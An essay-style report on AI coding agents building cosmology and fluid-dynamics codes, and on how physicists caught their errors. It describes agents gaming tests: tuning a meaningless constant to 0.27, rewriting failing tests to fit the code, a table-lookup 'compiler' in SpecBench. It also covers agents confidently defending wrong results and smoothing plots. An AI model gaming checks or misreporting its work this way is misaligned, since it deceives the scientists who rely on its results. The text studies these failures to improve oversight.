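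The evidence that the general prompt failed is uncertain. One pass through the development log recorded a failed request to reconsider followed by a domain hint, but a second pass recorded only the hint. The log does not show who proposed each fix, so the attribution relies on Nguyen's recollection, checked against the agent's review of its session logs. The transcripts could have settled the question, but they were no longer on the disk by the time of the audit.

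The wording of the prompt would matter. An agent told to "reconsider the architecture" can do so and still keep its current design. It could instead be asked to list every routine in CLASS-PT that produces multipoles and justify its choice among them. Neither prompt contains any physics, but the second is harder to satisfy without comparing the branches.

The redshift-space problem did not evade the reference tests, although Nguyen's abstract says that all three events the agent could not resolve alone did. Six tests failed, some of them badly, until the redesign, but they did not reveal the cause. This weakness calls for a different remedy from an error that passes the tests, which requires better tests or a human who inspects the code. Here the failed tests were already a clear reason to call someone, but there was no rule for when to do it.

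More specific tests might also have located the cause. Since CLASS-PT uses pre-computed projections when damping is off, the agent could have switched off damping in both programs and compared the multipoles again. Agreement would have pointed to the damping and the routine that handles it, while disagreement would have revealed other faults in the old calculation. The agent could also have run a comparison with $f$ set to zero, which removes the effect of galaxy motions and makes the damping equal in all directions. Someone has to think of such comparisons, but they are a standard way to isolate a fault and do not require knowing the answer.

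### A crash with a physical cause

Ho describes a related failure in Aether.jl, which had no reference code to consult. A three-dimensional simulation of turbulent, magnetised gas with radiative cooling crashed while running on several GPUs. The agent searched the logs for a software bug, but the cause was an interaction between the numerical method and the physics.

The code calculates the flow between cells from values at their faces, which it estimates by fitting a curve to the averages in neighbouring cells. This step is called reconstruction. High-order curves are more accurate where the gas varies smoothly, but near a sharp jump they can overshoot, giving a face value above or below the values in all the nearby cells. Interstellar gas has many sharp jumps. Warm gas at about 10,000 kelvin lies next to cold gas at about 100 kelvin, and the density can change by a factor of more than 100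 across a shock.

Small overshoots can cause serious errors in such gas. The code normally finds the heat energy by subtracting the energy of motion and of the magnetic field from the total, and in cold, fast gas the heat may be only about 1% of that total. If the total is 100 units and motion and magnetism account for 99, a code that overestimates the 99 by 2% gets a heat energy of about −1 and a negative pressure, which is impossible.

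In Ho's simulation, the overshoots drove a runaway in the magnetic field. The remedy was to use monotone reconstruction and implicit cooling. Monotone reconstruction keeps the estimates at the faces within the range of the neighbouring cells. Implicit cooling calculates the heat loss from the state at the end of each time step instead of the beginning, which keeps the calculation stable even when the gas cools very quickly. According to Ho, diagnosing the problem required a physicist.

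A crash on several GPUs looks like a software problem, and communication errors between processors are a common cause of such crashes, so the agent's first guess was sensible, as it had been in CLAX-PT. In both projects, the agent then kept looking for the kind of fault it had first assumed. The Aether.jl case is weaker evidence, however, because Ho gives it only as a brief example and did not test whether a hint about the software, or more time, would also have led the agent to the cause.

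A crash log is also a poor guide to this kind of error. It records where the program stopped, which can be many time steps after the first bad value appeared and in a different part of the code. Plots of the magnetic field and pressure in the steps before the crash would be more useful, as would a rerun with a lower-order reconstruction. If the lower-order run doesn't crash, communication between GPUs is probably not the cause.

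### When to call a human

After the redesign, Nguyen adopted an escalation rule under which a human reviews the work if about five to ten sessions pass without steady improvement in the target measure. Nguyen estimates that the rule would have flagged the redshift-space problem at session 30 instead of session 56. The 26 sessions in between were nearly half of the project.

The "Ralph loop" that Mishra-Sharma suggests sends the agent back to work even when its design cannot reach the target, which only produces more attempts. The limit of 20 rounds restricts the wasted work but does not bring in a person.

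The rule is easy to automate because the tests already produce the numbers. A script could store the largest error among the six multipoles at the end of every session and alert the physicist when it stops falling. But requiring every session to improve on the last would trigger reviews even when the work is going well, because fixing one error can temporarily increase the total if that error had been cancelling another. A looser rule, such as requiring a new best value every ten sessions, can miss a stalled project, because an agent that tunes coefficients may keep finding slightly better ones indefinitely.

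Even when the rule works, it takes effect only after five to ten sessions, which is one to two working days at the project's average of just under five sessions a day. A lower threshold would save some of that time but interrupt the physicist more often, including for problems that the agent was about to solve. Nguyen chose the threshold after the fact, from a single project in which the stall was long and obvious, and the rule's rate of false alarms is unknown.

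Much also depends on what the reviewer does. Nguyen reports that a general request to reconsider the design achieved nothing, so the same request at session 30 would probably have failed too. The estimate of 26 saved sessions assumes that a reviewer would recognise the problem at session 30, after seeing fewer failed attempts than Nguyen had by session 56.

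## Solutions that pass the tests and are rejected by the physicist

The redesign of CLAX-PT on 8 April 2026 brought seven of the nine spectra within tolerance. The matter and galaxy quadrupoles still differed from CLASS-PT by 1% to 2% near the ripples. The next day the agent got all the tests to pass by fitting a single number, 0.27, that has no meaning in the theory, and it committed the change. Nguyen rejected it, and a correct formula replaced it 50 minutes after the commit.

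### How the number got into the code

The agent traced the remaining error to the tree-level spectrum, the part of the prediction that involves no loop integrals. In real space the formula is

$$P_{\rm tree}(k) = P_{\rm nw}(k) + e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}\left(1 + k^2\Sigma^2\right)P_{\rm w}(k)$$

Here $P_{\rm nw}$ is the smooth part of the linear spectrum, $P_{\rm w}$ the ripples and $\Sigma^2$ the damping. The bracket is there to prevent double counting, as *Time-Sliced Perturbation Theory II* (2016) shows. The one-loop correction already includes the first effect of the large-scale flows, which lowers the ripples by $k^2\Sigma^2 e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}P_{\rm w}$. The tree-level part has to add the same amount back. With $x = k^2\Sigma^2$, the sum is

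$$e^{-x}(1+x) - x\,e^{-x} = e^{-x}$$

so the flows count exactly once. This works only if the coefficient of $x$ in the bracket is 1.

The agent made that coefficient adjustable. Nguyen describes the change in words, and the most natural way to write it is

$$P_{\rm tree}(k) = P_{\rm nw}(k) + e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}\left(1 + \alpha\, k^2\Sigma^2\right)P_{\rm w}(k)$$

The agent then ran a grid search over $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and kept the value with the smallest worst-case error. At $\alpha = 0.27$ the error was below 1% in all nine spectra.

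The fault was actually in $\Sigma^2$. The redesigned code damped the loop part according to direction, but the tree-level part still used the same damping in every direction, which the agent had taken from the simpler branch of CLASS-PT. If $k^2\Sigma^2 = 0.5$, the growth rate $f$ is 0.7, and the small $\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$ term is left out, the correct tree-level formula multiplies the ripples by 0.91 across the line of sight and by 0.58 along it. The agent's version used 0.91 in every direction. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.27 lowered this to 0.69, which is wrong both across and along the line of sight but closer to a typical value.

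Nguyen asked the agent, "what does α correspond to in the perturbation theory derivation", or had it copied the number from CLASS-PT? The agent confirmed that neither the derivation nor the program contained it. Nguyen then pointed out that the tree-level part needed the same direction-dependent damping as the loop part. The fix took three lines of code, which moved the tree-level calculation inside the existing loop over angles. The result has the form that Chudaykin and colleagues give:

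$$P_{\rm tree}(k,\mu) = (b_1 + f\mu^2)^2\left[P_{\rm nw} + e^{-k^2\Sigma_{\rm tot}^2(\mu)}\left(1 + k^2\Sigma_{\rm tot}^2(\mu)\right)P_{\rm w}\right]$$

All nine spectra passed again, this time without a tuned number. The finished code's largest error is 0.89% for the quadrupole and 1.43% for the hexadecapole, while the version with $\alpha$ stayed below 1% everywhere. The two sets of figures may not use exactly the same measure of error, but an agent judging by worst-case error alone would have no reason to prefer the correct formula.

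### Free parameters and fudge factors

The project's written rules had banned fudge factors from the start. Under those rules, even a 0.2% failure meant a real bug, and a reviewer would reject any multiplicative correction tuned to pass a test. The agent didn't report $\alpha$ as a violation because it treated it as a free parameter of an existing physics formula. Nguyen thinks the agent followed the rule's wording but missed its principle. That seems generous, since $\alpha$ can fairly be described as a multiplicative correction tuned to pass a test. The agent more likely failed to recognise that the rule applied.

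The confusion is understandable, because the calculation already contains bias coefficients such as $b_1$ and counterterm coefficients such as $c_s^2$, which cosmologists fit to data. Each represents a physical effect, and the theory determines how that effect varies with wavenumber and angle. When a test compares two programs, both use the same values, so these coefficients cannot hide a difference between the programs. But $\alpha$ existed only in the new program, and the agent fitted it to the difference between the two.

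Some legitimate numbers are harder to classify. Chudaykin and colleagues add the $b_4$ term as a stand-in for higher-order effects of galaxies' random motions, and leave its systematic derivation to later work. They also choose a wavenumber, 0.2 $h$/Mpc, to separate long waves from short ones when calculating $\Sigma^2$. The exact answer does not depend on this choice, so they treat any remaining dependence as a small theoretical error. A rule against every number chosen by hand would therefore forbid parts of the reference code, so numbers have to be judged by what they stand for and what determined their values.

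### A constant fitted at one point

A fitted constant can hide a missing variable as long as that variable doesn't change. Suppose a program should multiply the ripples along the line of sight by $e^{-0.5(1+f)^2}$, but the programmer leaves out $f$ and writes $e^{-0.5}$, which is 0.607. The correct value at $f = 0.7$ is 0.236, so multiplying the program's result by 0.389 makes a test at that $f$ pass.

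| Growth rate $f$ | Correct value | Program with the constant 0.389 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.236 | −27% |
| 0.7 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.164 | 0.236 | +43% |

The growth rate is about 0.7 at redshift 0.38, where Nguyen reports the accuracy of CLAX-PT, and about 0.5 today. The patched program would therefore be wrong for nearby galaxies even if the cosmological parameters stayed the same.

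Nguyen likewise argues that $\alpha$ was calibrated to one cosmology at one redshift, so a test suite that checks only the fiducial point could not reveal the error. But Nguyen also writes that the project compared the code with CLASS-PT at several cosmologies from the beginning, and that these comparisons did not catch $\alpha$. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the comparisons at other cosmologies were not among the tests that the agent ran before the commit, or did not cover the quadrupoles.

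The tests may also have run and passed. If the undamped ripples are 4% of the spectrum's height, the 27% error in the table changes the whole spectrum by less than 0.4%, which is within a 1% tolerance. In that case, testing at more cosmologies would have helped only if the tests examined the ripples separately from the smooth part. Nguyen recommends more varied parameter points but doesn't report how much error $\alpha$ caused at any of them. Someone could measure this error, because the project's commit history and its reference spectra for other cosmologies are public.

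### What setting α to zero showed

Nguyen caught the problem partly by asking what $\alpha$ meant. The paper also credits a limiting-case check, which sets a parameter to an extreme value and compares the result with the one expected there. With $\alpha = 0$, the errors in real space rose above 1%, which Nguyen took as a sign that $\alpha$ was compensating for a defect elsewhere in the code.

The size of the effect is plausible. In the earlier example, the correct factor in real space is 0.91 in every direction. Setting $\alpha = 0.27$ gives a factor of 0.69, which for ripples of 4% changes the spectrum by about 0.9%, just within the tolerance. Setting $\alpha = 0$ lowers the factor to 0.61 and raises the change to 1.2%, which slightly exceeds the tolerance.

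But the check is weak evidence on its own, because removing a term that the theory requires also makes the errors grow, and the theory requires this one with a coefficient of 1. The result at $\alpha = 1$ is more informative. All three real-space spectra passed and only two quadrupoles failed, which suggests a fault in something that differs between real space and redshift space. The agent had this result before it began the grid search.

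### A missing pressure term

The defect Ho found in Aether.jl was a missing pressure term, not a tuned number. The agent had ported a published Riemann solver, a routine that calculates the flow between two cells from the state of the gas on either side. The port passed the standard shock tests, but without the pressure term it lacked the improvement that was the reason for using this solver.

The improvement concerns flows at low Mach number, meaning flows much slower than sound. Standard solvers add a kind of numerical friction, proportional to the difference in velocity between the two cells and to the speed of the fastest wave. This keeps shocks stable, but in slow flows it is far too strong and damps eddies that the grid could otherwise resolve. Minoshima and Miyoshi (2021), in *A low-dissipation HLLD approximate Riemann solver*, multiply the friction term in the pressure by a factor

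$$\phi = \chi(2-\chi)$$

Without a magnetic field, $\chi$ is the Mach number, capped at 1. The factor is therefore 0.19 at Mach 0.1 and about 0.02 at Mach 0.01. At Mach 1 and above, it equals 1, and the pressure formula is the same as in the original solver.

The shock tests missed the defect because a version of the solver without a working correction should pass them too. Minoshima and Miyoshi found that their solver and the old one gave indistinguishable results in standard shock tubes. According to Ho, finding the defect required checking the algebra line by line against the paper.

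A test with slow flow would probably have found it too. Ho's published test suite includes one, the Taylor–Green vortex, in which large eddies break up into smaller ones. Ho's version has no viscosity, so all the loss of kinetic energy comes from numerical error. With the corrected solver for unmagnetised gas, the scaled loss rates at Mach 0.1 and Mach 0.01 agreed to within 1% of the peak rate. With the standard solver, the peak was 32% higher at Mach 0.01 than at Mach 0.1. Ho doesn't say whether this test existed when the agent ported the solver. It would have been a fairly obvious choice, since the source paper's full title describes the solver as being for "a very wide range of Mach numbers".

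### Specification gaming

Nguyen connects $\alpha$ with specification gaming, which means optimising a measure instead of the purpose it is meant to serve. A grid search over a meaningless number reduces the largest error in the tests without making the calculation correct. The term does not imply deceit, and the agent answered truthfully when Nguyen asked about $\alpha$. Specification gaming describes the Aether.jl defect less well, because nothing suggests that the agent dropped the pressure term to pass a test.

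In *vibe physics*, the theoretical physicist Schwartz reports similar behaviour in a project on particle collisions, where Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. When Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band, the agent left out one standard source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. The measure here was how a plot would look to a physicist, rather than a test.

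In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem in ordinary software. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test uses both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table.

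Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between the two pass rates as gaming, which is a broad definition because an agent can also fail to make features work together through incompetence. Their design would still suit simulation codes. If the physicist had hidden the reference spectra for some cosmologies from the agent, the agent could not have fitted $\alpha$ to them. The hidden tests would also need to be sensitive enough to detect the ripples.

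Rejections in ordinary software usually have more mundane causes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 3,225 bug fixes that four coding agents submitted as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline. Maintainers had closed 1,497 of the fixes (46%) without accepting them. The researchers read a random sample of 306 of these rejected fixes and found no clear reason for rejection in 49.3% of cases. The most common reason they could identify was inactivity, at 17.3%. Failures in the automatic build and tests accounted for 6.9%, incorrect or incomplete fixes for 5.6%, and the choice of a different approach for 2.6%.

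None of the study's categories describes a fix that gives the right numbers for the wrong reasons. This does not show that such fixes are rare, because the sample contains only rejected changes. A maintainer who relied on the tests would have accepted a change like $\alpha$, so the study would not include it.

### Whether only a physicist can catch such errors

Nguyen claims that when a wrong mechanism produces the right numbers, only the physicist can detect the error. The same paper proposes two automatic safeguards, and the claim would be too strong if they worked. One is a parameter audit, in which the agent has to name the corresponding physical quantity in the reference theory each time it adds a parameter. The other is to rerun the tests before every commit with each tuned coefficient set to a limiting value.

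The episode itself is good evidence for the audit. The agent could recognise that $\alpha$ was not in CLASS-PT, since it said so as soon as Nguyen asked. It only needed to be asked, and a script can prompt it with the same question whenever a change introduces a new constant. Someone with no training in cosmology could also have asked it.

The answers may be less reliable in other projects. When Schwartz asked the agent to check some formulas, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper and plausible justifications for them. An audit should therefore include evidence that a second reader can check, such as an equation number or a line of the reference code. Schwartz had other companies' models check the agent's work, and they caught some errors, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms.

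A term's presence in the reference code doesn't prove that it is correct either. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) compares a new calculation with CLASS-PT and traces the differences partly to CLASS-PT's approximate treatment of damping. A more exact program could contain a term that CLASS-PT lacks, and an audit that accepted only terms found in the reference code would wrongly flag it.

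Limiting-case checks depend on the choice of limit. A sharper one than $\alpha = 0$ follows from the rule against double counting. For small $x$, the correct tree-level factor is

$$e^{-x}(1+x) \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

so it should barely differ from 1. At $x = 0.1$ it is 0.995, while the version with $\alpha = 0.27$ gives 0.929. This check needs no reference code, and because it looks at the ripples alone, the smooth part of the spectrum cannot hide the error. Aether.jl provides an example of an uninformative limit. One of its unit tests confirms that the low-Mach solver for unmagnetised gas gives the same result as the standard one when the scaling factor is 1. A solver whose correction never takes effect would pass that test too.

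Someone has to know which limits matter. Schwartz had to name standard cross-checks one by one, and each exposed bugs. Each took the agent about five minutes once Schwartz had named it. A physicist can write such checks down before the work starts, which still requires expertise, but the physicist then doesn't have to notice every bad patch.

A parameter audit would not have found the Aether.jl defect, because the agent had added no parameter. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends a method better suited to omissions, which software engineers call mutation testing and Barnes calls falsification testing. A person or an agent deliberately breaks part of the code and checks that at least one test fails. In Aether.jl, this would mean switching off the low-Mach correction and running the shock tests. They would all still pass, showing that none of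 them tests the correction. The method needs no knowledge of fluid dynamics, but some deliberate changes don't affect correct behaviour, and someone has to distinguish these from real gaps in the tests.

Checks of this kind also matter when an agent only sets up a calculation for an established program. In an example from *FUSION* (2026), a paper on agents that run nuclear-physics codes, a general-purpose assistant used the wrong convention for nuclear radii and made every radius 22% too large. The program gave no warning and produced a smooth, plausible curve. The FUSION system requires its agent to start from a verified input file and pass a numerical check before it reports a result. The paper presents these controls as a way to make mistakes that trigger no warning easier to detect, not as a replacement for physical judgement.

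## Building a solver with no reference code to copy

The agent that wrote CLAX-PT could compare almost every intermediate number with CLASS-PT. Baker and colleagues had no such program to draw on for spectroxide. Claude Code wrote all of spectroxide's roughly 12,000 lines from published papers, using Rust, a compiled language about as fast as C. The field's established program is CosmoTherm, but its developers offer the main code only on special request and describe it as "a mess" on the Cosmological Thermalization Project's website.

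The project had about 400 tests when Baker and colleagues released a preprint in April 2026, and more than 950 when the paper appeared in December. The test suite still missed five serious physics bugs, all of which the physicists caught.

### What the solver computes

The early universe was a hot mixture of photons, electrons and atomic nuclei. Its radiation had a blackbody spectrum, which depends only on temperature. That radiation is now the cosmic microwave background, and it still matches a blackbody to within about 50 parts per million. A process that released energy, such as the decay of an unknown particle, would have distorted the spectrum slightly, and the shape of the distortion depends on when the energy was released. Cosmologists label times by redshift $z$. At redshift $z$, distances were $1+z$ times smaller than now, so a larger $z$ means an earlier time.

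Three processes reshape the spectrum. Compton scattering exchanges energy between photons and electrons but keeps the number of photons the same. Double Compton scattering, which produces an extra photon, and Bremsstrahlung, the radiation from an electron that passes close to a nucleus, can both change that number. Before a redshift of about 2 million, all three were fast enough to turn any added energy into a slightly hotter blackbody, which leaves nothing to detect. Between about 2 million and 300,000, photon production was too slow, but Compton scattering still spread the energy across the spectrum. The result is a $\mu$-distortion, whose size is

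$$\mu \approx 1.401\,\frac{\Delta\rho}{\rho}$$

where $\Delta\rho/\rho$ is the added energy as a fraction of the energy in the radiation. After a redshift of about 10,000, Compton scattering was too slow as well, and the energy left a differently shaped $y$-distortion with $y = \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\rho/\rho$.

These signals are so small that ordinary rounding and grid errors can hide them. The spectroxide documentation page *Module electron_temp* warns against using the full formula for the electrons' equilibrium temperature, because its numerical error is about 0.1%, a hundred times a signal of order $10^{-5}$. The solver therefore calculates only the departure from a blackbody.

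### Twenty-one hours without supervision

At first the physicists gave the agent little more than three key references and the instruction to build such a solver in Rust. The agent worked for about 21 hours in four sessions over two days. In the first session it read the papers and wrote about 3,100 lines of code with 54 tests.

In the second session the agent audited its own code. It found missing terms in the Compton scattering, an incomplete coefficient for double Compton emission, a 40% error in the cooling of matter by cosmic expansion, a 5% violation of energy conservation, and a bremsstrahlung coefficient with the wrong units. In the third session it fixed these errors and built a Python interface. In the fourth it added tests and began drafting the paper. By then the code had about 5,600 lines and 101 tests, and it could handle added heat but not added photons.

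The agent made these fixes autonomously and without a reference code, and energy conservation and units helped expose the errors. But the audit was not thorough enough, and the Bremsstrahlung coefficient and the expansion cooling both later turned out to be wrong. The agent may have missed part of each fault or introduced a new one during the repair. The session transcripts, which might have settled this, no longer exist.

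Baker and colleagues say the code from this phase already contained the physics bugs they found later. That cannot be true of all five bugs, because one concerns photon injection, which the project added afterwards.

### Three weeks of supervised work

About three weeks of intensive supervised work followed. The physicists chose a process to add and named a limit or published value to test it against. The agent wrote the code and the tests. The physicists then plotted the results over published figures and reported any differences, but they rarely read the source code.

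This worked well when they could give the agent a target number, for example that $\mu$ divided by $\Delta\rho/\rho$ should be 1.4, not 0.66. The agent can calculate that ratio itself, switch off one process at a time to see which affects it, and tell when the error is gone. The target doesn't have to be exact. At a redshift of 1 million, where the code returned 0.66, the correct value is about 1.16, because some of the energy has already turned into a hotter blackbody. Both 1.4 and 1.16 are far enough from 0.66 to show that something is wrong.

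Progress stalled when the physicists could say only that the spectrum looked wrong at low frequencies. The agent then had to work out which feature was wrong and by how much. Baker and colleagues found that current models struggle to compare plots in this way. During debugging, the agent also tended to start unrelated refactoring or try several fixes at once, making it hard to tell which fix had worked. Requiring the agent to plan before each change reduced the problem.

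### A stray division by the electron density

Bremsstrahlung needs an electron and an ion, so its rate per second is proportional to both densities, $n_e n_i$. The solver measures time in units of the average time between a photon's collisions with electrons, which is proportional to $1/n_e$. Converting the rate to this unit cancels the electron density and leaves only $n_i$. The correct coefficient is

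$$K_{\rm BR} = \frac{\alpha\,\lambda_e^3}{2\pi\sqrt{6\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-x_e}}{\theta_e^{7/2}\phi^3}\;\sum_i Z_i^2\, n_i\, g_i$$

The only quantities in the coefficient with units are the length $\lambda_e$ and the number density $n_i$. The product $\lambda_e^3 n_i$ has no units, as the rest of the solver requires. The agent's version had an extra division by $n_e$, which gave the coefficient units of cubic metres.

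The universe now contains about 0.2 electrons per cubic metre. Their density grows as $(1+z)^3$, so it was about $2\times10^{11}$ per cubic metre at redshift 10,000. The extra division therefore made Bremsstrahlung too weak by a factor of about $10^{11}$. In cubic centimetres, the same mistake would have weakened it by a factor of only about $2\times10^5$. A correct result doesn't depend on the choice of units, so running the code in two systems of units would also have revealed the error.

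The bug survived 375 tests. Runs with added heat hardly noticed it, because double Compton scattering dominates there. Every test that was sensitive to Bremsstrahlung was a self-calibrated test, meaning that its expected value came from the output of the code it was testing. The faulty kinetic-energy function from the beginning, which forgets to square the speed, shows the difference:

```python
assert kinetic_energy(2, 3) == 3  # copied from the code's output
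assert kinetic_energy(2, 3) == 9  # worked out from the formula
```

The first line passes as long as the bug is there and fails once someone fixes it. Programmers legitimately use such tests to detect unintended changes, but the tests don't show whether the original value was right. They can also keep a bug in place, because an agent that sees the failure may undo the fix. The spectroxide agent also tended to change failing tests to fit the code.

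The physicists found the error when they added photons at a single frequency and compared the result with published curves. Baker and colleagues name one independent test that would have caught it. At redshift 10,000, photons with a thousandth of the thermal energy should have an optical depth of about 24, so only about 4 in 100 billion ($e^{-24}$) should escape absorption, but with the bug nearly all of them do.

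The online documentation of spectroxide may still contain a trace of the error. It gives the correct formula, then a second version, described as the one in the code, with $n_i/n_e$ in place of $n_i$. That version is right only if its unspecified prefactor contains another factor of $n_e$. The comment doesn't show that the code is still wrong, but it could lead an agent that reads it in a later session to put the division by $n_e$ back.

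### Errors in equilibrium and energy balance

Another bug concerned the balance between emission and absorption. Double Compton scattering and Bremsstrahlung change the number of photons $n$ at frequency $x$ at a rate proportional to

$$1 - n\,(e^{x} - 1)$$

when photons and electrons have the same temperature. Here $x$ is the photon energy divided by the thermal energy. For a blackbody, $n = 1/(e^x-1)$, so the expression is zero and nothing changes. The agent wrote $1-n$ instead. At $x = 0.01$ this makes absorption about 100 times too strong, because $e^{0.01}-1$ is only about 0.01. The bug was the source of the 0.66. No test can have compared $\mu$ at that redshift with an independent value, since even a tolerance of 40% would have exposed the error.

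Two further bugs distorted the spectrum but left the energy correct. The solver loses a little energy at each time step, and an early version put it back by adding a small correction to the spectrum. The agent gave this correction the shape of the Compton source term for no physical reason, and over hundreds of steps the corrections added up to a false $y$-distortion. The correction should have had the shape of a small temperature change, which has no observable effect.

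In the other case, a temperature change was the wrong answer. When a process adds low-frequency photons, the plasma absorbs them almost at once. Their energy heats the electrons, which return it to the radiation through Compton scattering, creating a $\mu$- or $y$-distortion. The agent instead returned the energy directly as a temperature change, so the distortion disappeared. Both bugs involve the same choice of spectral shape, but the energy came from a numerical error in one and a physical process in the other, and a test that only adds up the energy cannot distinguish these sources.

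### A cooling term that cancelled itself

The last of the five bugs was in the equation for the electron temperature. Let $r = T_e/T_\gamma$ be the ratio of the electron temperature to the photon temperature. As the universe expands, matter on its own cools as $(1+z)^2$ and radiation as $(1+z)$. Without collisions, $r$ would therefore fall in proportion to $1+z$, which means

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -H r$$

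where $H$ is the expansion rate. Compton scattering pulls $r$ back towards 1. If $\tau$ is time measured in units of how long that takes, the equation without any added energy is

$$\frac{dr}{d\tau} = (1 - r) - \Lambda r$$

with $\Lambda$ equal to $H$ times the Compton relaxation time. Before atoms formed, $\Lambda$ was much smaller than 1 and $r$ settled almost immediately at the value that makes the right-hand side zero:

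$$1 - r - \Lambda r = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{1}{1+\Lambda} \approx 1 - \Lambda$$

The electrons are thus always slightly cooler than the photons and drain a little energy from them. The agent had written the cooling term as $-\Lambda(r-1)$, which gives

$$1 - r - \Lambda(r-1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{1+\Lambda}{1+\Lambda} = 1$$

and removes the cooling altogether. The wrong term looks reasonable because it has the same form as the Compton term. But it describes an expansion that brings the two temperatures together, when expansion actually drives them apart.

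The missing effect is a distortion of about $\mu = -3\times10^{-9}$. The tests added energy of around $\Delta\rho/\rho = 10^{-5}$, which produces a $\mu$ of up to $1.4\times10^{-5}$, so the error was about 0.02% of the signal. A run with no added energy would have isolated the error. Cooling should still produce a small distortion in such a run, but the faulty code left out the cooling and would have shown none. A tester who assumed that no added energy meant no distortion would have accepted that result as correct.

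The physicists noticed the error while reviewing the manuscript, because the temperature equation in the appendix made no sense. The bug was invisible in the numerical output that Baker and colleagues had examined. They say it was invisible in all numerical output, but looking directly at the cooling distortion could have revealed it, which is how they later found another fault in the same term.

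### Arguments for wrong results

When the physicists questioned a result, the agent often explained why it was right instead of looking for an error. It defended the missing Bremsstrahlung by saying that double Compton scattering dominates at all redshifts. It does dominate above a redshift of about 1 million, but Bremsstrahlung dominates below about 100,000. The agent also attributed the low $\mu$ of 0.66 to unusually efficient thermalisation. The faulty code probably did thermalise too efficiently, because it absorbed low-frequency photons too strongly, so the agent probably mistook a coding error for a physical effect.

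Baker and colleagues call this self-justification the most dangerous failure for scientific work, because it slows debugging. The agent gave up its explanations only after the physicists insisted on independent checks, such as working out the units or testing the equilibrium.

Chiang and He (2026) independently observed the same behaviour in *False Summit and Silent Drift* and call it confident misvalidation. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used Codex and Claude Code to simulate graphene growth, in which methane flows through a hot tube and deposits a single layer of carbon atoms on copper foil. The simulation used MOOSE, an open-source framework for modelling several kinds of physics together.

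Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the first version of spectroxide, produced three faulty versions of the surface reaction in a row. One left out the factor that slows the growth as bare copper runs out. The next used a fixed methane concentration instead of the local one. Another had an error in the gas density, and carbon covered 98.5% of the available surface within half a second. Chiang and He estimate that this was about 200 times too fast, based on an expected time of around 100 seconds. The factor may be larger, since the relaxation rate they give for the corrected model implies a time of about 1,700 seconds.

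The agent defended all three versions by arguing that the Damköhler number was small. This number compares the speed of the reaction with the speed at which gas arrives. A small value explains why the methane concentration is nearly uniform, but not how quickly the copper should fill up. GPT used the same argument in another run, where a bug had reduced the deposition to almost nothing. The argument was used to defend both far too much deposition and almost none, so it isn't evidence that either result is right.

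The study followed a single researcher, who also classified the failures, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. It occurred in three of the four combinations of model and instructions. Explicit rules taken from the literature cut the prompts needed for the last stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, but both models still defended wrong results. The rules evidently prevented many errors but didn't make the agents better at judging those that remained.

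The kind of question a supervisor asks may matter. In CLAX-PT, the agent admitted that its tuned number had no source as soon as Nguyen asked where it came from. Someone can look up the answer to that question, but an agent can argue about whether a result is physically reasonable. Chiang and He recommend calculating how long the copper should take to fill up before looking at the simulation. If the simulated copper fills up more than ten times faster than expected, they recommend rejecting any explanation until someone has checked the equations.

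### Review by other agents

Baker and colleagues also had other agents review the code, including Codex and helper agents that specialised in physics or programming. The most effective method was to tell a new agent that someone else had written the code and that the goal was a critical rebuttal. Models tend to agree with the user, so an agent told that the goal is criticism is more likely to look for faults.

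The reviewers found real bugs, including a calculation that used an out-of-date value and a mismatch between the methods for two energy integrals. They also reported faults that did not exist, and a physicist had to sort these out. The team does not say how many of each there were, so we don't know how much work the false alarms created. The team also did not test the hostile framing separately. The reviewers had a fresh context with no earlier commitment to the code, and some used a different model, so any of these factors could explain their success.

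The clearest failure involved the electron temperature. After the agent had corrected the cancelled cooling term, the physicists asked adversarial reviewers to check that part of the code, and the reviewers reported no remaining problems. The physicists then compared the cooling distortion with CosmoTherm's tables and found a discrepancy, which the development agent dismissed as expected. The agent found a missing normalisation in the same term only after a physicist had separately checked how the temperature evolved.

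Baker and colleagues attribute this to the reviewers' lack of physical intuition, though the kind of check may have mattered as much. A wrong constant changes the program's output, but it is hard for a person or an agent to spot by reading the equation. The reviewers might have done better if told to calculate the expected temperature ratio and compare it with the output.

A journal referee then ran a separate AI review of the public repository and found two defects that the internal reviews had missed. One was an example in the instructions that called a function with an argument it doesn't accept. The other was in the Python version of a formula for the fraction of added photons that survive. This version assumed the gas always stayed in ionisation equilibrium, which gives far too few free electrons after atoms formed, and it ignored helium. The agent had already corrected the Rust version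 but not the Python one.

In response, the project added a parity suite, which compares the two versions at several hundred points. Its first run found five more differences. None of the full solver's results depended on the faulty survival formula, but correcting it changed some limits on photon injection that the team had calculated with a faster approximation. The suite can't detect an error that both versions share, such as an equation the agent misread in a paper and used in both languages.

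### Checks that need no reference code

A solver with no reference code can still be checked against several kinds of expected value. Dimensional analysis takes the least effort. The agent could usually do it correctly when asked, and physics bugs became rarer and less severe once the physicists made it a standard step.

Simple hand calculations can also catch wrong inputs. In the graphene study, GPT set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the mistake went unnoticed for 13 prompts because the test checked only the pattern of the flow. The correct velocity can be calculated from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and width of the tube. Using the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin instead of the inlet's 300 in that calculation gives 14.6, although Chiang and He don't identify the cause of the mistake.

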